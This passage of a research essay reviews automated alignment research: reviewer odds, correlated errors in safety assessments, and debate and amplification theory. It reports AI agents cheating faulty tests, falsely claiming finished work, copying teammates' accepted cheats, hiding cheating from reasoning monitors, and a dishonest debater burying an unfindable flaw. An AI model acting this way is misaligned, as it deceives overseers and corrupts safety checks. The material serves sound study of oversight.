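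The counting argument proves little on its own, because authors don't pick documents at random. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet people and language models rarely write gibberish. The share of convincing proposals that are also sound depends on how the author arrives at them. One participant in the discussion suggested that a system trained to imitate human alignment researchers would fool reviewers no more often than those researchers do now. Training a system only to win approval would not specifically favor sound proposals over equally convincing unsound ones.

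### What a reviewer lets through

A reviewer who rejects most unsound research can still accept more unsound work than sound work if few of the proposals are sound. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 proposals, 5% of which are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. The reviewer then accepts 45 sound proposals and 95 unsound ones, so review raises the share of sound work from 5% to about 32%.

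If the agents learned to please this reviewer, so that 40% of the unsound proposals passed, the reviewer would still accept 45 sound proposals but would also accept 380 unsound ones. Only about 11% of the accepted work would be sound. The reviewer would have no warning of this, and could easily mistake the rise in the acceptance rate from 14% to about 43% for progress.

The general rule is that

odds of soundness after acceptance = odds before review × (pass rate of sound work ÷ pass rate of unsound work).

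Before review, the odds that a proposal is sound are 1 to 19. Acceptance by the first reviewer multiplies those odds by 9, while acceptance by the reviewer whom the agents have learned to please multiplies them by only 2.25. For 90% of the accepted work to be sound, the multiplier would have to be 171. A reviewer who accepted 90% of the sound proposals could then accept only about one in 190 unsound ones. Experiments with weak judges measure how accurate people are in practice. If two reviewers make the same mistakes, the second helps less than multiplying the odds again would suggest.

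In the 2022 discussion, Leike pointed out that rejecting bad work matters much more than accepting all the good work, because a developer can use more computing power to generate more proposals. A very strict reviewer might accept only 10% of the sound proposals and 0.1% of the unsound ones. This reviewer would accept five sound proposals and about one unsound one from the same 1,000, so 84% of the accepted work would be sound. Leike doubted that people could be this strict without help, but hoped that people working with AI assistants could be.

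Strict reviewers also have to reject good work when an AI system knows something that it can't justify. In Leike's example, a system writes a program that relies on its hunch that a certain number is prime. The reviewers have to reject the program even if the hunch is right, and use a slower one instead. Generating more proposals can make the result worse if the developer keeps whichever one the reviewer likes best, because a wider search is more likely to turn up a proposal with flaws that the reviewer misses.

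The share of proposals that are sound before review matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If half were sound, 90% of those the first reviewer accepted would be sound, and even for the reviewer the agents had learned to please, the figure would be 69%. Knowing how the agents came to write their proposals is therefore useful.

### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to decide whether to trust a piece of work. To check a string theory textbook, someone can read it and try to follow the claims, which is output-focused evaluation. They can also look at the authors' reputations and at how other physicists reviewed the book, which is process-focused evaluation. Most judgements mix the two. A detective believes a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because few people could make one up. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove little, because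 a superintelligence could invent it.

Human colleagues supply a lot of process evidence without being asked. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do good work, and each knows their own intentions even better. This makes imperfect checks more useful. A manager whose code reviews catch honest mistakes but not deliberate sabotage can still rely on them if she has good reason to think the programmer is honest.

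Reviewers may find it harder to justify trusting an AI system than a human colleague. A system trained on approval or test scores may play to its reviewers' biases or cheat on the test, even if it isn't scheming. Reviewers then have to judge from the output alone whether the system made an honest attempt, which they would assume of a colleague.

This weakens another of Leike's arguments. He wrote that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would face the same difficulty, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. But human researchers have process evidence when they judge one another's work, so they might manage that and still be unable to judge work of the same quality from an AI system. They also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer who wants expert-level work has to decide which experts to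 believe.

Developers can gather process evidence about AI systems by experiment. Suppose reviewers can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. Developers could train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust its work at level 3. But a scheming system could behave well at every level people can grade, so developers would also need evidence that the system is not scheming, perhaps from interpretability. Carlsmith also considers training a system to imitate one trusted researcher so closely that people could rely on its work where they can't check it. Nobody knows whether this would work, or whether any one person has written enough to train such a system.

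Leike was much less willing to extrapolate in this way. In 2022 he wrote that developers who mainly rely on generalisation are "flying blind", because they can't tell when it stops working. He wanted people to judge the output itself however hard the task became, with help from AI assistants that people would also check. Carlsmith thinks nobody knows how far such help can go. A large team of crowd workers probably could not judge new research in string theory, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the research. Carlsmith expects experts to do much better with AI research at their own level. As the systems improve beyond that, reviewers may learn less from the output and have to rely more on the process.

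### A number to raise, normal science and conceptual research

Some kinds of alignment research are much easier to judge by their output than other kinds. Carlsmith divides research into three domains by how people evaluate it, and in the easiest they only have to check whether a number has gone up. One such number is the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments like those of Burns and colleagues in 2023. An agent could try hundreds of training methods to raise it, and anyone could see which scored best. But the score would not show whether a small model supervising a larger one is a good stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

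Carlsmith calls the second domain normal science. It includes biology and physics, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. Baker and colleagues' 2025 research on reward hacking is an example. They trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid the cheating without removing it. A sceptic could repeat the training, count how often the model cheats and run new experiments to test other explanations.

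Scientists have made clear progress in such fields and often agree about it. Carlsmith credits contact with experimental data and the use of formal methods, such as mathematical proofs, some of which a computer can check. Progress is harder where these are scarce, as in economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. It should be easier in empirical alignment research, where researchers can study both a model's behaviour and its internals, run experiments at the speed of a computer, and often need less computing power than capabilities researchers do. They could lose this last advantage if they had to repeat the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, many times to find out what makes a model scheme.

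Carlsmith calls research conceptual if nobody can test it before they have to judge it, so people can only think about it and argue over it. One example is Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 analysis of risks from learned optimisation, which describes how a model might learn to pursue a goal of its own that fits what developers reward in training but later makes it act in ways they didn't intend. Researchers had little to test this on at the time, though better models have since let them study some of the ideas about deception that came out of such work. Whether research is conceptual in this sense doesn't depend on how difficult the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

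People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual work. Philosophers, forecasters and political thinkers have long disagreed about many of their main questions. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* gives an example from AI, where in 2021 many people could not tell whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how fast AI would take off. Readers of an AI system's alignment research might likewise see that its points are reasonable but not whether they are correct. On this view, grading the research would be only slightly easier than doing it, and training would teach the system to repeat its graders' mistakes. The essay later questions this objection, but it applies most strongly to conceptual research, where graders have no experiment to correct them.

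The overall safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, since nobody can safely test its conclusion. A capabilities team that misjudges a training method can try again after the run fails, but a developer who relies on a mistaken safety assessment may not get a second chance. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that capabilities research, which people can eventually judge by objective measures such as revenue, might be easier to automate however hard people worked on alignment.

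### Automating the empirical part first

Carlsmith proposes to automate empirical alignment research first and then use it to help automate conceptual research. This would be circular if building the first automated researchers required major conceptual advances that people could not make without AI help. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it will not require such advances, just as a developer might build an AI system that does physics without first doing much physics. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge conceptual work and on how far a system's good behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones.

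In one such experiment, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether those readers can catch them with AI help. To test forecasting, they could ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends.

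Experiments like these can show that a method fails, but success would be harder to interpret. Whoever plants a mistake in an argument already understands it, whereas the most dangerous errors in alignment research may be ones nobody has thought of. A method could also work well in string theory, where specialists know the right answer, and badly on questions where specialists disagree. How far the results carry over to alignment is itself a conceptual question, and people would have to do some of this conceptual work before they had a trustworthy system to help them. Carlsmith accepts that even the safety case for an alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, but hopes people could do most of the work involved.

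The plan also speeds up the part of the research that may need it least. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, and that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which matter. Africa thinks AI systems can suggest ways to make a worry precise but can't yet judge whether a suggestion captures the worry, and doesn't expect this to change within 18 months.

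If this forecast is right, the conceptual work left to people will limit how much automation can speed up alignment research as a whole. Carlsmith's plan overcomes this limit only if the experiments on evaluation succeed well enough for people to delegate conceptual work too. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments might show that even the best AI-assisted methods of judging the output don't go very far. Developers would then have to rely on process evidence for the conceptual work or keep doing it themselves.

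## How undetected errors could add up to false confidence

When reviewers cannot judge research from its output, it helps to know that the researcher was honestly trying to get it right, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that honesty would not be enough. They set aside deliberate sabotage by scheming agents. Even without it, the research might fail to find a way of aligning Agent N+1, but the developer would then know and could hold the agent back. They focus on a worse outcome, in which the research looks convincing and the overall safety assessment shows a low risk, but the agent is misaligned.

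Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as answers on honesty tests, to infer whether Agent N+1 is scheming, and this inference is hard to supervise. Agents that learn from human judgement will tend to be wrong where people are wrong, so some of their errors will get past human review. In most sciences, later work would expose these errors, but in alignment that work may come too late. The agents would have to get these judgements right the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to do that.

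The assessment can go wrong at two levels. A single study may reach a false conclusion, which the paper calls an output-level failure. In an aggregation-level failure, every study is sound within its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines them overestimates how much they prove together.

### Errors in a single study

Current models make many errors on difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that developers published in April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today. Human researchers make errors too, so the argument depends on AI errors being harder to catch than human ones.

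One reason to expect undetected errors is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the rest. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 errors in a batch of papers, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. After more training it makes 25, of which reviewers would notice five. Noticeable errors have fallen by 94%, but the agent still makes 20 that reviewers would miss. Human researchers also write to please their reviewers, but nobody has optimised them for approval to the same extent.

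Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from something no reviewer would check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by nine AI research agents, found an unfamiliar mistake in practice. Most of the unsupported numbers in those papers were real values from the agents' own files, attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A reviewer who only checked that each number appeared in the files would have accepted almost all of them.

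The volume of research makes both problems worse. More papers contain more errors, and reviewers who have to work quickly will miss a larger share of those errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project that assigned groups of agents a single topic or a whole field. The human researchers had not checked all of the output and did not know how much of it would hold up under checking.

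More capable agents may also rely on arguments that people can't follow, however long they spend on review. Once agents invent their own measures of progress, a hidden flaw in one will affect every later study aimed at raising the score.

There is some evidence, however, that AI systems can catch one another's errors. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. A supervising agent, instructed to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. An agent can check reported results against the record of what happened, but it has no such record for checking another agent's judgment about what a correct result implies for a future system.

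### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Combining studies can produce false confidence even if reviewers catch every error in the individual studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that a model's behaviour comes from a character that training has selected. If the theory is wrong, the papers could all mislead in the same direction.

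The paper gives no figures for this example, so the following ones are invented to show how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent passes each study with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. Each pass multiplies the odds that it is safe by 3. If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply those odds by 3^10, or about 59,000. A researcher who initially put the chance of scheming at 20% would now put it at about one in 236,000.

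Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming agent would then pass each study as easily as a safe one. The probability of ten passes is

- 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349 if the agent is safe, and
- 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035 if it is scheming.

The ten passes now favour safety by only about 10 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 2.4%, more than 5,000 times higher than before. If every agent would be certain to pass every study when the theory is false, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1 and the chance of scheming rises to about 6%.

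Extra studies that rest on the same theory soon stop helping. The table starts from a 20% chance of scheming and assumes that, if the theory is false, both kinds of agent pass with probability 0.9.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if one shared theory has a 10% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
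| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

The ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance that the theory is false, however many studies the agent passes. The developer would learn far more by testing the theory. If one more study cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.25%.

A developer can only test an assumption that somebody has noticed. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are obviously linked, but other links are harder to see. A thousand papers contain almost half a million pairs, and checking every pair could still miss dependencies that only appear among three or more studies. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and a friend records whether they match, any two of these three results are independent, but together they determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If Agent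 N+1 learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

An online commenter on the work of Bowkis and colleagues thought that better aggregation could not catch a mistake in how a whole field frames its question. The commenter cited aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers used many methods, including formal verification, to confirm that automated systems met their specifications. Aircraft still flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. Human-factors researchers from outside the field had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing.

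A developer might try to simplify the problem by having an agent pick a few key papers. The assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter, and that judgement is just as hard to check.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Shared assumptions can lead human researchers to make the same errors. AI systems have additional sources of shared error, because copies of one model have identical weights and different models learn from much the same data. Several experiments have measured how much AI systems' errors overlap.

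Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. On the main set of questions the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes on the same kinds of question.

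The overlap was larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models from different developers on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to about two.

An obvious response is to have one developer's model check another's, but this may help less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to read from the internal activity of 15 open models whether each one treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly moved, from 9.8% to 8.9%,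 and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A checker from another family lowers *ρ*, but the gain disappears if that checker makes more mistakes of its own.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Researchers ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models confidently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, because their answers are consistent. All three studies used short questions with known answers rather than judgements about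 alignment research, so their figures show that shared error is common among AI systems, but not how common it would be in a safety assessment.

Alignment methods can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) point out that if ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they fail under the same conditions. They assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could cause such failures, such as when judging a task is not much easier than doing it. They judged RLHF, a version of it that uses AI raters, and weak-to-strong training to be vulnerable to the same five. These judgments rest on reasoning, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call them highly uncertain. If they are right, though, good results from all three methods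 should count as much weaker evidence than three independent successes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together read one another's results, so an error can pass from one agent to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose.

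Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the automatic tests had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If two agents each cheated 4% of the time independently, both would cheat in about 1 case in 600. If the second agent always saw the first one's accepted code,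 both would cheat in about 1 case in 27.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the next agents to see those cheats still cheated 34% of the time. Agents could also continue cheating on a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

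Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. None of the code was labelled as accepted. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share ended at 12%. In smaller teams, warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record.

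Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on the second one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a coding problem with one faulty test.

The experiments are good evidence that agents' errors are not independent, and that testing agents one at a time can miss this. The AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, so the experiments are not evidence that reviewers would overlook the errors. But an error that a reviewer did overlook would enter the shared record as accepted work, and agents copied accepted cheats most.

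### Why self-correction may come too late

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and later corrected it. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. They could be wrong for those 18 years without serious harm, and experiments kept producing results that did not fit the theory. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. A field can also become less reliable over time, and its members may not be able to tell.

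Alignment researchers cannot safely run the decisive test on a powerful agent, so a developer may not discover that an assessment was wrong until after deploying the agent.

This is less of a problem for early agents. If a developer wrongly clears an agent too weak to do much damage, its misbehaviour can expose the mistake without causing much harm, and the developer can take account of it in the next assessment. But some assumptions will hold for weak agents and fail for strong ones. These would pass every early check, and each success would make people more confident in them.

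### Human review as a feedback loop

A commenter under Leike's January 2026 post similarly argued that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model or a few closely related models did the research, nobody would be able to correct the mistakes. Reviewers also couldn't check the doubtful judgements separately, because they run through all of the work, including the coding.

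Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry, but he expected a period in which AI systems would do more and more of the work while people still evaluated the important results. During that period, people would notice shared errors and could change the agents' prompts to avoid them. He thought most of the small judgement calls did not matter much.

The reply has some merit, because copies of a model share corrections as well as errors. One new prompt can reach every copy of an agent, whereas a hundred human researchers with the same bad habit would each have to be corrected. This should work well for unfamiliar mistakes that are obvious once pointed out, such as the revealing file name. It doesn't help with errors that the reviewers also make, because they will never see a reason to change the prompt. Someone also has to decide which results are important enough to review, and a result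 that looked routine may contain a false assumption.

In the post, Leike suggested having models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication catches accidents and careless work. But if the replicating agents share the original agent's mistaken assumption, they will confirm the mistake. Kohli's limit of 2.6 votes was for models from different developers, and copies of one model would probably do worse.

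The value of the feedback loop depends on how often reviewers notice such errors, and Leike gave no estimate. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to measure this by giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them and counting how many flaws they catch. Its author never ran the experiment and now thinks the original design would mostly not work.

Leike's reply also covers only the period in which people can still evaluate the results. He wrote that it was not very clear how to go much beyond human level, and that the automated researcher would have to work this out. The commenter doubted that people would be able to evaluate the results for long. An agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week may, like experienced scientists, learn to recognise promising research without being able to explain how. Developers would then have to follow its judgement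 without understanding it or give up much of the speed.

Developers can avoid part of the difficulty by choosing tasks where an objective score replaces fallible human judgement. Anthropic cited the argument of Bowkis and colleagues when it explained why it took this approach in its August 2026 experiments, which had AI agents work on failures with public benchmarks. This keeps reviewers' biases out of the scoring, but people must still decide what to conclude about the next agent from good scores.

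### Two incomplete remedies

If developers cannot rely on reviewers to catch errors, they need agents that make fewer. Bowkis and colleagues expect some benefit from training reviewers better, directing them to the important decisions in a study and organising their discussions. They doubt this would be enough, because human judgement would still limit what reviewers could catch, so they also examine two more ambitious approaches.

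One approach is to train agents on tasks that people can supervise and hope the skill carries over. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because anyone can check those predictions. The two tasks look alike, and an agent that predicts well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

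To find out whether the skill has carried over, developers would need either to grade the agent on the original task, which they could not do in the first place, or to have a theory of how training generalises that was good enough to predict the outcome, which they lack. Models already do well on fuzzy tasks such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could train for it directly. They are less worried about skills carrying over from training to deployment, because developers can continue training on deployment data.

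The other approach is scalable oversight, which includes debate and amplification. Many of its methods break a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge more easily. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how far results from a small deceptive model apply to Agent N+1. If people misjudge that, the mistake carries into every assessment that cites the experiment. Breaking up a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that is true of alignment research is an open question.

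Combining the answers to smaller questions is a further problem. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which each conclusion follows from earlier steps, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another. A method could answer every smaller question correctly and still, by treating the answers as independent, arrive at a probability of one in 236,000 when the correct figure was 2.4%.

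Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to improve both approaches, and do not claim that either must fail. Engineers who write safety cases already use Bayesian networks to diagram how uncertain claims depend on one another, and alignment researchers could do the same for the links they know about. Researchers could also test whether agents correctly combine the probabilities of related events. To reduce how much people have to read, they could have an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score those studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. But this score rewards agreement with the original research, so an agent could get a perfect score while preserving a false assumption shared by all of it.

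## What formal theory says about supervising a stronger system

Scalable oversight works only if people can settle a hard question by judging easier ones. Theorists have tried to establish when that is possible. Most of their proofs model the human judge as a simple program and the AI systems as much more powerful, untrusted programs. The proofs show which questions the simple program can decide correctly with help from the powerful ones.

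### Amplification, one round at a time

Christiano and colleagues call the person who supervises H and the model in training X. Each round of iterated amplification has five steps.

1. H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone, and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question, and H asks further ones in the light of the answer.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
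4. X trains on many such questions and answers, until it can give the team's answer without the team. Researchers often call this step distillation.
5. Copies of the improved X help H in the next round.

Suppose H has to decide whether a new test would catch deception by Agent N+1. H might ask how often the test caught models that researchers had trained to deceive, how often it flagged honest models, and whether Agent N+1 could have read about the test in its training data. H can split the first question into one question for each experiment, then split each of those into whether the code did what the paper describes and whether the reported numbers match the logs. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. Once X has learned to compare numbers with logs, H can ask it about a whole experiment, and once it can judge an experiment, H can ask it about ten.

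If every question splits into five over six levels, the final answer draws on 15,625 of the smallest questions, although H never combines more than five answers at a time. H's time is still limited, so Christiano and colleagues trained another model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. In their toy experiments, this took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to a program that stood in for H, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

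The method assumes that H and several copies of X together do better than one copy of X. The improvement can be small, since X can still learn from a team that does only 10% better. The copies can also work one after another, so the problems don't have to be ones that many workers can tackle at once.

Errors are a greater difficulty. In the experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level because a correct answer depended on several correct answers below it. Suppose, with invented figures, that X gets the smallest questions right 99% of the time and that every larger answer needs all five of its parts to be right. Accuracy then falls to 95% one level up, 78% two levels up and 28% three levels up. If the five parts were instead independent pieces of evidence and the majority decided the answer, the answer one level up would be wrong about once in 100,000 times. Whether splitting a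 question helps therefore depends heavily on how the answers combine. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their toy tasks do not show whether people can split up real questions.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, but neither system has to defend a lie, because both can give the same answer.

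In one example from the debate proposal, Alice and Bob are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of the passport or compare every possible destination. A full justification would cover a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single path through it. A debater only has to refute one of the opponent's points to win. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

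Irving and colleagues supported this hope with a theorem. They modeled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system supplies a solution to check, the program can also settle NP problems such as Sudoku. Each further round of statement and reply lets it settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially and both debaters play optimally, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

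In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until the judge *H* approves.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some subtraction and one primality test instead of about a billion tests.

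The judge may not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge has to inspect. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, so a billion steps need about 33. The paper also proves that a judge can decide everything that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the assumptions hold, human reading time is not the obstacle. But the count leaves out the time it takes to understand the bits, and it relies on Bob to find the faulty step.

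The 2018 theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The judge makes no mistakes about the small question at the end.
- The debaters have unlimited computing power and find the best possible arguments.
- They are about equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute.
- They compete. If they both gained from agreeing, they could settle on the same lie.
- The judge can inspect the facts in dispute. Two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

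Training would also have to produce debaters with good strategies. Irving and colleagues described how training might cycle between honesty and lying. Two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies because they never encounter any, and one of them could then start winning by lying again. They called the theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a program as the judge. Given only six pixels of a handwritten digit, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, the correct answer won 88.9% of the time. This worked well only if the dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance. A dishonest debater who could change its answer during the debate did much better.

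### Flaws that nobody can find

In the theorem, Bob can find any flaw because his computing power is unlimited. Real debaters have limits, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit them. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but neither of them can tell which step is false. If Bob picks a step at random for the judge to check, he has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. Even if the judge checked 500 different steps, the chance would be only 50%.

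*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about factoring to explain how Alice could construct such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. The example starts with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find the factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. Whichever interval he picks, Alice divides it into ten again.

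The judge has no good rule for such a case. If the judge accepts an argument until someone finds a flaw in it, Alice wins with a false conclusion. If the judge rejects an argument whenever Bob insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, the judge also rejects long honest arguments. The problem also arose outside number theory, in Barnes's experiments, without anyone designing the arguments to cause it.

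One earlier solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, they would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This prevents debaters from hiding flaws in the argument, but it gives up debate's main attraction, the ability to go straight to the point in dispute.

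### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that part in turn. They repeat this until they reach a last small question, which a human judges. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly. Bob also incurs penalties along the way if his estimates at one level don't fit those he gave at the level above.

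Suppose Alice's 1,000 steps form ten chapters of ten sections, with ten steps in each section. Bob says that exactly one step is false but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each chapter a 10% chance of containing it, each section of the chosen chapter 1%, and each step of the chosen section 0.1%. To earn a large reward, Alice must find a place where Bob is badly wrong. But she can't locate the false step either, so she will almost certainly end up at a sound one. Bob's estimate there is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so he defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

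Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining by dishonesty on average and requires computing power comparable to hers. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only if claims are split into very few parts at a time. Alice could meet this condition with the 1,000-step argument by halving it ten times.

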